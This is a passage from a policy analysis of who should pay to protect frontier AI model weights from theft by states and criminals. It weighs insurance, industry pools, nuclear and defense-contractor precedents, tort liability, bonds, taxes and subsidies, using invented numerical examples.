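Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, and think businesses using AI agents could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Their report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such cover. Even so, they don't expect ordinary insurance to handle the most extreme risks.

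### Can insurers act as regulators?

Some people want developers to buy insurance mainly because insurers would then police them. An insurer that would have to pay for a theft has a reason to inspect the developer's security, demand improvements and charge careless companies more. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contrasts insurers with private auditors whom developers would choose and who wouldn't pay for the harm if they were too lenient. Its example is American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

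*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when regulation by insurance should reduce harm overall. Trout also works for AIUC but did this research without its funding. Competition, overconfidence or too little money to pay damages may lead an uninsured company to take less care than is best. Insurance then reduces that care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices increase it. The insurer acts as a regulator only if it increases care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

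Suppose the developer in the invented example believes that its baseline risk is 15 percent when it is really 30. Uninsured, it spends $174 million on security. A policy priced on the true risk would lead it to spend $287 million, which would make the model safer. But the developer wouldn't buy the policy. By its own estimate, going uninsured costs $448 million a year in security and expected losses, while security and the premium together would cost $675 million. Only a company that is forced to buy insurance, or is afraid of a large loss, would buy the policy.

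Trout therefore favors a legal requirement to insure, which he thinks should focus on catastrophes and bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. He expects insurers to help most with large accidents that harm people other than customers, because customers can discipline a careless seller themselves. A theft that harms a hospital fits this description. But the requirement would help outsiders only if developers were liable to them, since otherwise the insurer would have no claims to prevent.

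The size of the policy also affects how much an insurer can justify spending to reduce the risk. On a $50 million policy, halving a 7.7 percent risk of theft saves the insurer about $1.9 million a year in expected claims. That might pay for a few inspectors, but hardly for a serious attempt to break into a frontier developer to test its security. On a $5 billion policy, the saving would be $194 million. At today's limits, insurers have little money at stake and little leverage, because a developer can easily do without a small policy.

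Insurers have failed at this before. Trout cites critics who found that insurers underpriced risk to win customers and encouraged companies to comply only on paper or hide information. Something similar could happen in AI. The Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could in some cases deny executives personal liability cover if a safety issue had been reported internally. Denying cover would punish executives who ignore a warning, but it could also make them prefer not to receive warnings in writing.

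### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout prefers a single specialist insurer that covers all the major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. With no competitors, the insurer couldn't lose business to a rival that asks fewer questions, and a mutual has little reason to overcharge its owners. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. All three work for AIUC, so the paper isn't independent support for Trout's idea.

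If two rivals each refuse to build a $1.2 billion facility because the other hasn't, a single insurer covering both could solve the problem by making the facility a condition of cover. The two facilities would cost $2.4 billion in total, while without them the rivals face combined expected losses of $5.1 billion a year.

But sharing losses weakens each member's incentive to prevent them. Suppose five developers form a mutual and split the loss from every theft equally. A member that suffers a $5 billion theft then bears only $1 billion of the loss. If the mutual neither sets standards nor charges careless members more, each member will spend just $73 million on security, and its risk of theft will be 17 percent. Each would like the others to spend more, so all five have good reason to vote for strict rules and then evade them. The mutual would therefore need inspectors with real access.

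Developers may resist this because the inspectors would learn where their competitors' defenses are weak. A record of these weaknesses would also be valuable to spies. And a mutual run by competing companies could set lenient standards that suit all its members, especially where the losses fall on outsiders.

It would also remain a small pool with a few very large risks. Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside money, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests for extreme AI risks in general. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Leung and colleagues think these bonds haven't appeared for AI because nobody has agreed on an event that would trigger payment. Anyone can check an earthquake's magnitude, but a secret theft of weights couldn't trigger a payment until somebody discovered it.

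### Pools and backstops

Nuclear power faced the same shortage of cover in the 1950s. No insurer would accept unlimited liability for a nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. At first, private insurers covered $60 million per accident and the government the next $500 million. From 1975, payments by reactor operators gradually replaced the government's share.

Today, the operator of each American nuclear plant buys $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers add up to roughly $16 billion. Above that, operators owe nothing automatically, and Congress has to decide how to compensate the victims.

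The middle layer gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. Reddy writes that this is partly why operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which monitors safety across the industry. But they founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, which was a strong reason in itself, so it is hard to tell how much the shared payments influenced the decision.

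After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction and grounded planes, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2002, Congress created a backstop, a government promise to cover losses above what private insurers pay. Insurers must now offer terrorism cover. Once total insured losses from an attack exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible of 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines of insurance. The government pays 80 percent of the losses above the deductible, up to a total of $100 billion. It charges no premium in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

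This backstop probably wouldn't apply to a theft of weights. It covers violent or dangerous acts meant to coerce the public or the government, and a spy who quietly copies a file isn't trying to coerce anyone. A later attack with the stolen model might qualify.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining these precedents: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal cover for the worst cases. The effect on security would depend on how each layer is financed.

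Suppose a theft costs outsiders $20 billion and the law makes the developer liable for all of it. A private insurer pays the first $1 billion, five developers share the next $9 billion equally, and the government pays the last $10 billion. The developer still bears its own $5 billion loss. In each row, the developer also counts the costs in the rows above.

| What the developer takes into account | Total loss it counts | Security spending |
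|---|---|---|
| Only its own loss | $5 billion | $287 million |
| Its one-fifth share of the pool | $6.8 billion | $352 million |
| The private insurer's layer, if the premium reflects security | $7.8 billion | $384 million |
| The government's layer, if it charges a fee that reflects security | $17.8 billion | $631 million |
| Its rivals' shares of the pool, if they can charge it for the risk | $25 billion | $766 million |

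A free government backstop leaves the developer spending $384 million on security, about half the social optimum. Victims would be much better off than without the scheme because they would be compensated, but the developer would still ignore most of the harm when deciding how much to spend. The shared layer adds some pressure from the developer's four rivals, each of which expects to pay about $139 million a year for its lapses at a 7.7 percent risk of theft.

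The government could close most of the remaining gap by charging developers for its promise to cover losses. To set the fee, it would have to estimate how likely a theft is at each developer, which private insurers find hard. But even a rough fee, with a large discount for passing a demanding security test, would give developers better incentives than free cover.

Such a scheme suits nuclear power better than frontier AI. Dozens of reactors share the cost of the middle layer, and a nuclear accident is hard to hide. With five AI developers, each share would be large, and the companies compete far more fiercely than nuclear plants do. To file a claim, a victim would also have to know that a stolen model caused the harm and whose model it was. If a state uses the weights in secret, nobody files a claim and no layer pays out.

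## Who pays for defense against states in the nuclear and defense industries?

Insurance is unlikely to pay out after a state secretly steals a model, so the money has to go into preventing the theft. People usually expect their government to defend them against foreign states. National defense is the standard example of a public good. It protects everyone in the country, including those who don't pay for it, so private buyers would buy too little and governments fund it through taxes.

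Protecting model weights fits this description only in part. When an intelligence agency exposes a foreign hacking group, every developer becomes safer, but a locked server room protects only one developer's weights. That developer gets some of the benefit and could pay for the room, while the rest goes to outsiders it can't charge. But the developer knows much better than any government where the copies are, who needs access to them and how much a new restriction would slow research.

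Suppose that in the invented example states account for 20 of the 30 percentage points of risk, and that only an isolated facility can stop them. Stopping criminals and insiders costs $0.8 billion a year, and stopping states as well costs another $1.2 billion. Stopping states is worth $1 billion a year to the developer and $4 billion to outsiders. Society should want the developer to spend the extra $1.2 billion, but the developer won't do so unless others contribute at least $200 million a year. American nuclear plants and defense contractors face similar problems, and the government has divided the costs differently in each industry.

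### Nuclear power limits what the operator must repel

Since 1979, American rules have included a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a nuclear plant's operator must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, maintains one version for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) toughened its security requirements after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an employee and can come in several groups from different directions. They may also use vehicle bombs on land or water, or attack the plant's computers. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret, and the NRC can update these details as intelligence changes without rewriting the rule. Each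 operator writes its own security plan, which the NRC approves and tests with mock attacks.

The NRC requires its licensees to defend against attacks up to the largest that a private security force can reasonably be expected to repel. By law, it can't consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, though it can when it compares ways of providing that protection. The planner in the earlier sections would ask whether another dollar of security prevents more than a dollar of harm. The NRC's standard could require more or less security than that test would. It depends partly on which weapons private guards may legally carry, which has nothing to do with how much damage an attack would do.

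Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, license applicants don't have to protect specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person" (FindLaw, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The rule dates from 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. It was meant to clarify that private companies weren't responsible for stopping attacks that usually only a foreign military could carry out.

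An operator must still defend against some attackers sent by foreign governments, because the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on their nationality or sponsor. Guards should be able to stop a small team of foreign government saboteurs with ordinary weapons, since they have to be ready for such a team anyway. A much larger attack would exceed the operator's duty even if no government were behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also says it can raise the threat level without breaking the 1967 rule, for instance if private guards get better equipment.

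Public authorities are responsible for helping with larger threats. One petition asked the NRC to make operators build shields against aircraft, but the NRC preferred to rely on airport and airline security. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* notes that the 2007 rule covers attacks by land, water and internet but not by air. Relying on airport and airline security makes economic sense because screening passengers protects every building a hijacker might choose, while a shield protects one plant.

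Some commenters on the rule wanted a clear line where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC replied that a fixed line was neither possible nor desirable. If an attack exceeds the design basis threat, it expects the guards to keep fighting, though less effectively, while federal and local authorities send whatever help they can.

The total cost of this security is hard to determine. The NRC estimated that replacing private guards with a federal force could cost the government more than $1 billion a year and require over 7,000 new employees, but that estimate doesn't measure what operators spend now. The NRC's official analysis of its 2007 rule found almost no cost to operators, because orders issued in 2003 had already required them to buy the extra protection. Such analyses count only the costs a new rule adds, so a government that tightens security by order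 and later writes the order into a rule can report almost no cost for the rule.

Nuclear plant operators pay for their own guards and barriers, though some can pass the cost on to customers. Where a state regulator sets electricity prices, it may let the operator recover the cost. An operator that sells in a competitive market can't charge more just because its plant needs guards and a gas plant doesn't.

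Politics also affects where the line is. Since 2001, Congress has argued about how strict plant security should be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). In June 2026, the NRC proposed changes to its security standards, during a broader Trump administration effort to build reactors faster and more cheaply. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said the changes would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists (The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026)).

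### Defense contractors can put security into the price

A company that wants to work with American military secrets has to join the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order set up in 1993. It must follow detailed procedures for protecting classified information and report on them to a Defense Department agency. If it breaks the rules, it can lose the clearance it needs for classified work. Employees who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison.

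A separate contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, covers sensitive but unclassified defense information on contractors' own computers. The Defense Department checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Many contractors now need an independent company's assessment to win a contract.

Nuclear security rules exist because an accident or attack would hurt people outside the plant. Mitch and colleagues point out that the rules for defense contractors exist to let the government share its own information safely with private companies. The government is both the customer and the main victim of a theft, so it has good reason to pay for the protection.

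The government pays for contractors' security through the price of its contracts. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it repays the contractor's allowable costs, including a share of overheads such as security. Under a fixed-price contract, each bidder must include an estimate of its security costs in its bid. If every bidder must meet the same rule, all the bids go up and the government pays most of the cost. A company that does more than the rule requires may lose the contract to a cheaper rival.

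How much the government pays also depends on how much of the company's business comes from the government. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion a year on protection against states and spreads the cost evenly over all its work. If 90 percent of that work is for the government under cost-reimbursement contracts, the government pays $1.08 billion. If the share is 5 percent, as it might be for a frontier developer, the government pays $60 million and the company has to cover the other $1.14 billion. It can try to charge its private customers more, but they may leave if rivals don't have the same costs.

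A company with few government contracts can also refuse. A nuclear plant can't operate without a license, but a firm can stay out of classified work if the rules cost more than the work is worth. In the example, protection against states is worth $1 billion a year to the developer, and the government contributes $60 million, which leaves the developer $140 million short of the cost. If private customers won't pay more, it should accept the rules only if its government work earns more than $140 million a year in profit. The government can therefore have some influence without being a large customer, as long as the developer's own losses from theft already justify most of the spending.

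Small companies have a harder time paying for security, because many of the costs don't shrink with the size of the firm. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told researchers and officials that the contractor rules were a serious barrier to defense work, and some have avoided it. The government offers small companies free advice and training, but they still have to pay for new systems and regular assessments.

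### What happens when nobody checks

In their case studies of security rules, Mitch and colleagues found that companies often fell short when regulators let them vouch for their own compliance. The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When its inspector general audited a sample in 2019, it found contractors that didn't require a second login step, managed known weaknesses badly and left sensitive information poorly protected. The department later switched to independent assessments. In health care, the government likewise found widespread violations once it began auditing hospitals and other organizations on its own initiative.

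Checking compliance also costs money, and governments don't always provide it. The office that enforces American health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while breaches and complaints increased. A program that approves cloud services for federal agencies couldn't keep up with applications, so some agencies used services it hadn't approved. The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade. The law authorizing its chemical security program expired in 2023, and the department lost the power to enforce the program.

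Industry groups also had problems. The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't follow them fully until Congress gave the industry body power to impose penalties in 2005. In the payment card industry, independent tests found that some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies could get certified with serious flaws.

Detailed rules had no clear advantage over flexible ones. One security manager told the researchers that the precise rules for classified work were easy to understand and follow. Others found such rules too rigid, or said they encouraged companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about security. Flexible rules let a company choose the cheapest protection that works at its own site, but a regulator then has to judge whether the plan is good enough, which takes more expertise and time.

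These findings are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues couldn't conclude which system protects companies best, because little data on companies' security is public. Companies with missing safeguards might have done even less without the rules, and a company with a perfect audit might still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Still, the contractor audits suggest that it is risky to pay a developer to defend itself and then accept its own report that it has done so.

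### Where the comparison with AI fails

Neither industry's system was built for the theft of a frontier model, which combines features mostly found separately in the two industries. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, as with a nuclear plant, and the likely thief is a foreign intelligence agency, as with military secrets. But the weights belong to a private company that sells mainly to private customers, so the government can't rely on its power as a buyer as much as it can with defense contractors.

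It would be a mistake to extend to AI developers the rule that excuses nuclear plant operators from defending against foreign enemies. A military attack on an American power plant would be an act of war, and the threat of retaliation makes it unlikely, so the rule excuses operators from preparing for something that hardly ever happens. States steal secrets all the time, however, and the same rule would excuse AI developers from defending against the threat that most justifies spending more on security than their own interests warrant.

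Help from outside is also less useful against a thief who copies a file. An attack on a nuclear plant is obvious, and guards can delay the attackers until the police arrive. But a spy may finish copying the weights before anyone notices, and reinforcements can't undo the theft.

The test of what a private force can reasonably repel applies better to AI developers. Private companies can't match a government's intelligence gathering or threaten a foreign state with retaliation, just as plant guards can't use the most powerful military weapons. But developers can vet their staff and build isolated data centers. A regulator could reasonably ask more of them now that RAND thinks SL5 is feasible for running finished models.

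A regulator could also limit the strictest rules to the models that need them. The NRC doesn't make research reactors defend against the design basis threat, because most hold only small amounts of material that is hard to handle or disperse. Because there are only a few frontier developers, inspectors could spend far more time on each one than they can on each of a million health care organizations.

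### Who should pay for the facility?

The table shows four ways to pay for the $2 billion facility. The facility ends the risk of theft in all four cases, so society gains the same $5.5 billion a year, but the developer's financial position varies a lot.

| Arrangement | Developer pays | Government pays | Developer's yearly gain or loss from having the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for everything | $2.0 billion | Nothing | −$0.5 billion |
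| Government pays for everything | Nothing | $2.0 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Government pays for defense against states | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| Government adds only what the developer wouldn't pay to stop states | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.3 billion |

In the first and last rows, a law would have to make the developer build, because it would be better off without the facility.

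The argument for making developers pay is that they create the danger and decide how many copies of a model to keep. Free protection could encourage them to keep models that aren't worth protecting. If a model brings the developer and its customers $1.5 billion a year after all other costs, and protecting it takes $2 billion, society is better off without it. The developer will give the model up if it has to pay for the protection, but will keep it if the protection is free. The largest developers can also afford the bill, as Anthropic's cash reserves show.

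However, a developer has no control over how badly a foreign government wants its model, and a conflict between two countries could suddenly make adequate protection far more expensive. Smaller companies might have to leave the market. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict requirements could slow American developers and help foreign competitors that don't face them. If those competitors' models are equally dangerous and less well protected, the requirements lose part of their benefit.

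The case for government funding is that most of the benefit goes to the public, so taxpayers would be paying for their own safety. The same intelligence work could also protect several developers. But the government doesn't know how much a developer would have spent anyway. If the developer in the example claims that a theft would cost it $2 billion instead of $5 billion, stopping states appears to be worth only $400 million a year to the developer, which can then ask for a subsidy of $800 million when $200 million would do. If the government instead repays whatever the developer spends, the developer has little reason to look for cheaper protection.

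The government could run the defenses itself, but the NRC's objections to federal guards at nuclear plants also apply to AI companies. The NRC warned that two groups of employees with different bosses would both be responsible for safety in an emergency. At an AI company, federal security staff might also need access to the systems that hold the weights, which would add insiders and give the government more control over the technology. Public funding can also end, as the chemical program's loss of its legal authority shows.

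Responsibility could be split at a defined threat level, with developers defending against attacks up to that level and the government against anything larger. The level could be RAND's OC4 class, a year-long operation by 100 people. The nuclear rules suggest defining it by what attackers can do, so that nobody has to prove which country sent them. A hired team could then test the developer's defenses up to that level, much as mock attackers test nuclear plants.

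The same walls, locks and staff checks stop both criminals and spies, so a developer could label as much of the cost as possible "defense against states" and bill the government for it. The developer would also get $1 billion a year of protection for its own business at taxpayers' expense. The government could reduce both problems by paying a fixed amount for the extra protection and charging the developer for its share of the benefit, though it would again have to estimate the developer's losses.

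A split also requires the government to commit to its part. The 1967 rule relieves nuclear operators of the duty to defend against states without assigning anyone to build the missing defenses. That works tolerably well for power plants because the country has an army anyway, but no one will build an SL5 data center for some other reason. If the law required developers to stop only the smaller attacks and the government did nothing about states, $5 billion a year of expected losses would remain in the example.

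## Would liability make developers spend enough?

A government can also change how much developers spend on security, without funding or mandating it, by making them compensate the people a theft harms. If the developer in the invented example had to pay for outsiders' losses in full, it would treat them as its own and spend the socially optimal $766 million a year. How close real developers would come to the optimum depends on tort law, the rules under which injured people can sue whoever harmed them.

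### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Applied to each additional precaution, this test is much the same as the marginal rule.

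Suppose a court decides that reasonable care means spending $766 million. A developer that complies pays for the security and bears its own remaining expected loss, for a total of $939 million. If it spends less, it is also liable to outsiders, and its total cost is at least $1.63 billion. It therefore complies, and the model is as safe as under strict liability.

The two rules differ in who bears the remaining risk. Even at the social optimum, a 3.5 percent chance of theft costs outsiders an expected $693 million a year. The developer pays this under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the same problem for AI agents that act on their own, and suggests that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, favors the stricter rule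 because it would move the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

Strict liability also affects whether a developer keeps a model. Suppose a model earns $1.2 billion a year before the costs of security and theft, and its customers gain nothing beyond what they pay for. Under a negligence rule, the developer keeps the model because security and its own losses cost only $939 million. Under strict liability, the cost is $1.63 billion, so the developer gives the model up, which is also better for society.

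Negligence relies more on the court's judgment than strict liability, under which the court has to measure the harm but doesn't have to decide how much security was enough. If a court in a negligence case accepted the industry's current practice, roughly SL3, as reasonable care, developers would have no legal reason to spend more on stopping state attackers. If it required $1.5 billion of spending, the developer would still comply, because that would cost slightly less than being liable.

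### When a thief does the harm

Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime. They make exceptions when the crime was foreseeable, and American crime victims have sued businesses for failing to protect them. A developer would struggle to argue that the theft of its weights was unforeseeable, since developers' own safety policies discuss it.

RAND's 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* argued that developers already face substantial legal risk if they don't take reasonable care in storing, testing or deploying their models. Those that lag behind the industry's best safety practices are more exposed. But the primer said it was uncertain how courts would treat misuse by third parties, and that American states would probably differ.

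There is a precedent for holding companies strictly liable for damage that thieves cause. In 1973, thieves broke into an explosives storehouse near Anchorage and blew it up to hide an earlier theft. The Alaska Supreme Court later held that the companies responsible for it were strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. To apply this rule to AI, a court would have to accept that keeping a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, as keeping explosives is. It would also have to extend the rule to harm that happens far away and perhaps years later.

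### What the developer expects to pay

Even if the law makes a developer liable, it will rarely expect to pay for all the harm:

- A hospital has to show that a stolen model was behind the attack and whose model it was. The developer can reply that the attacker could have used an open-weight model instead.
- If nobody discovers the theft, nobody sues.
- Courts don't compensate a country for losing a military lead, and foreign victims may be unable to sue in the developer's country. Tort law also often excludes purely financial losses, such as a supplier's lost sales after an attack closes its customer's factory.

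The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose courts would compensate half of outsiders' losses, there is a 40 percent chance that someone discovers the theft and traces the harm to the developer, and victims win half of those cases. The developer then expects to pay 10 percent of outsiders' losses, or $2 billion per theft. The table shows what it would spend on security under strict liability, and under negligence if courts set the standard of care at $766 million.

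| Share of outsiders' losses the developer expects to pay | Spending under strict liability | Probability of theft under strict liability | Society's yearly loss compared with the social optimum under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $287 million | 7.7% | $592 million | $287 million |
| 10% | $358 million | 6.5% | $363 million | $358 million |
| 50% | $571 million | 4.5% | $57 million | $766 million |
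| 100% | $766 million | 3.5% | None | $766 million |

Partial liability can provide most of the benefit of full liability. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay half of outsiders' losses still spends almost $200 million too little, but this costs society only a tenth as much as having no liability.

Negligence can do better still because a developer that meets the standard owes outsiders nothing. In the example, the developer complies if it would otherwise expect to pay at least 20 percent of outsiders' losses. Below that, it is cheaper to ignore the standard and occasionally pay damages. This advantage is probably smaller in practice, because victims also have to prove what was wrong with the developer's security, which they can't see.

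In theory, courts could make up for the cases that never reach them by awarding more in those that do. The developer in the 10 percent example has a one in five chance of paying $10 billion after a theft. For its expected payment to equal the full $20 billion, a court would have to award $100 billion. A developer facing such an award would have a strong reason to hide a theft, or to avoid looking for one.

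### Losses too large to pay

A company that can't pay the full damages it could owe is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company has too little reason to take care, because it can't lose more than it owns. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since the policy would mostly pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Under a negligence rule, the company may still take reasonable care if it has enough to lose, even if it couldn't pay for all the harm.

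The problem is worse with a stolen model because the theft reduces what the developer can pay victims. If a developer is worth $6 billion and a theft costs it the usual $5 billion, only $1 billion is left for them. Even with perfect courts, the developer counts a loss of $6 billion and spends $324 million on security. It would also ignore a negligence standard that required it to spend $766 million. If the theft alone would wipe out the developer, liability adds no incentive.

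By contrast, Anthropic, one of the largest developers, could pay for a theft of the size in the example, though perhaps not for a catastrophe. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. The invented $20 billion is little more than 1 percent of that, and much less than the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand when it filed for the sale.

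If outsiders stood to lose $2 trillion, the socially optimal spending on security would be about $7.7 billion a year. A developer that expected to lose at most $131 billion would spend $1.9 billion, and society would be almost $17 billion a year worse off. If the developer expected to lose up to $1.5 trillion, it would spend $6.6 billion, close to the optimum. The most a developer could lose is probably somewhere between those two amounts. A company can sell new shares to pay damages, but its market value would collapse after a theft that harmed people on that scale, and courts can't normally make shareholders pay more than they have invested.

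### Charging for disasters before they happen

No court can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts themselves. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the disaster it risked as well as the harm it did.

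Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.01 percent chance each year that a theft leads to a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but nobody will be able to collect damages for it. Suppose also that there is a 2 percent chance each year of a near miss, in which a thief uses the model to do $100 million of damage. If a court awards $50 billion in punitive damages after each near miss, the developer expects to pay $1 billion a year in punitive damages, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

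The award would be 500 times the actual damage. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil accepts that his plan needs punitive damages without malice or recklessness, so a legislature might have to change the law. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

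The plan works well only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes, which may not be true of model theft. Criminals who misuse a stolen model may end up in the news and in court, but a spy agency that uses one quietly leaves no near miss to punish. Developers might then spend too much on stopping criminals and still too little on stopping states.

### Compulsory cover, bonds and taxes

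Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. For the $6 billion developer in the example, $20 billion of compulsory cover would raise security spending from $324 million to $766 million if the premium depended on how good its security was. The insurer would break even at a premium of $693 million a year. Insurers don't offer anything close to $20 billion of cover today, so the requirement could stop small companies from training frontier models. It may be right to stop a company that can't pay for the harm it risks, but doing so would also protect the largest developers from competition.

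A bond avoids the need for an insurer. The developer deposits money in advance and loses it if someone steals the model. Before they dig, American coal companies post such bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land. A $20 billion bond would give the developer the same incentive as full liability, and no victim would have to prove anything. But if tying up the money cost more than about 3 percent a year, that cost would exceed the bond's $592 million benefit to society. A developer could also keep its bond by concealing a theft, which is harder to see than an abandoned mine.

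A tax scaled to risk doesn't depend on anyone discovering a theft. The government would charge each developer the expected loss its model imposes on outsiders. In the example, the tax would be $1,549 million a year at the private optimum and $693 million at the social optimum. Moving to the social optimum would cost the developer a net $265 million before tax but save it $856 million in tax, so the developer would move. A flat tax on every frontier model wouldn't improve security, though it might discourage companies from building marginal models.

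Like the fee for a government backstop, the tax would be based on rough estimates, but they don't need to be exact. If the government assumed an external loss of $10 billion when the true loss was $20 billion, the developer would spend $571 million, and the mistake would cost society only $57 million a year.

### What developers and legislators want

In the latest statement by a developer's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that regulation shouldn't replace or weaken existing tort liability. AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, he wrote, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault", and complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He also rejected the view that liability alone can ensure safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier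 Essay*, agreed that liability is vital but isn't enough by itself.

Keeping developers liable even when they comply with the rules is important for security. If compliance were a defense and the law required only SL3, a developer would have no legal reason to exceed it. But Amodei would mostly preserve existing law and favors a negligence standard over a general rule of strict liability.

Dividing responsibility by fault, as Amodei wants, could also greatly reduce what a developer pays after a theft. If a jury assigned 90 percent of the blame to the thief, the developer would pay only 10 percent of the damages, and the victims would have to collect the rest from a criminal or a foreign state. In the example, a 10 percent share is too little to make the developer meet the negligence standard. In certain cases, some American states instead let victims collect the full damages from any one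 of the responsible parties. Amodei was writing about AI harms in general, so he may not have had thieves in mind.

In the autumn, Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). After the draft leaked and safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Disclosure rules affect liability because victims need evidence. A law that made developers report thefts would help a hospital prove its case, even if the law didn't cover damages.

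OpenAI asked Congress in September for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). None of these is a liability rule, but incident reports could help victims sue developers, including OpenAI.

Several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Khanna's five-step plan, described by Semafor, also included liability and criminal penalties. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposed a new corporate offense for preventable harm by AI agents. But criminal fines, like damages,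 are limited by what the company can pay.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims when a system causes harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Product liability suits a customer harmed by a faulty chatbot better than a hospital attacked with stolen model weights, because the developer never sold the thief anything and the weakness was in the developer's data center, not its product.

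Fines for unsafe conduct don't require a victim to prove harm. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes a bill that would allow civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency shutdown order. The bill is mainly about AI systems that go out of control. A similar fine for inadequate security would require an inspector to find the weakness first, and at $2 million a day it would take 133 days to exceed the net $265 million that the developer in the example saves each year by spending too little.

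## When do standards, subsidies or public provision work better?

Liability is one way to make a developer take other people's losses into account. A government can also require a minimum level of security, pay part of the cost of security, or provide some of the security itself. The best choice depends on why developers spend too little.

| Why developers spend too little | Instrument that deals with it most directly |
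|---|---|
| Most of the loss falls on outsiders | A tax on the remaining risk, full liability or a subsidy |
| Each developer waits for its rivals | A common minimum standard |
| Customers can't see how good the security is | Disclosure and independent audits |
| The developer couldn't pay the damages | A minimum standard or compulsory insurance |
| Information is expensive to gather but cheap to share | Public provision |

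### A subsidy of 80 percent

In the invented example, another dollar of security at the social optimum of $766 million prevents one dollar of expected loss, but only 20 cents of that loss is the developer's own. The developer will spend that much only if its last dollar costs it 20 cents, so the government has to pay the other 80. In general, the right rate is

E / (L + E),

which is the share of the loss that falls on outsiders. The baseline probability of theft and the effectiveness of security spending don't appear in this formula. The government only has to know how the loss is divided, although that is hard enough.

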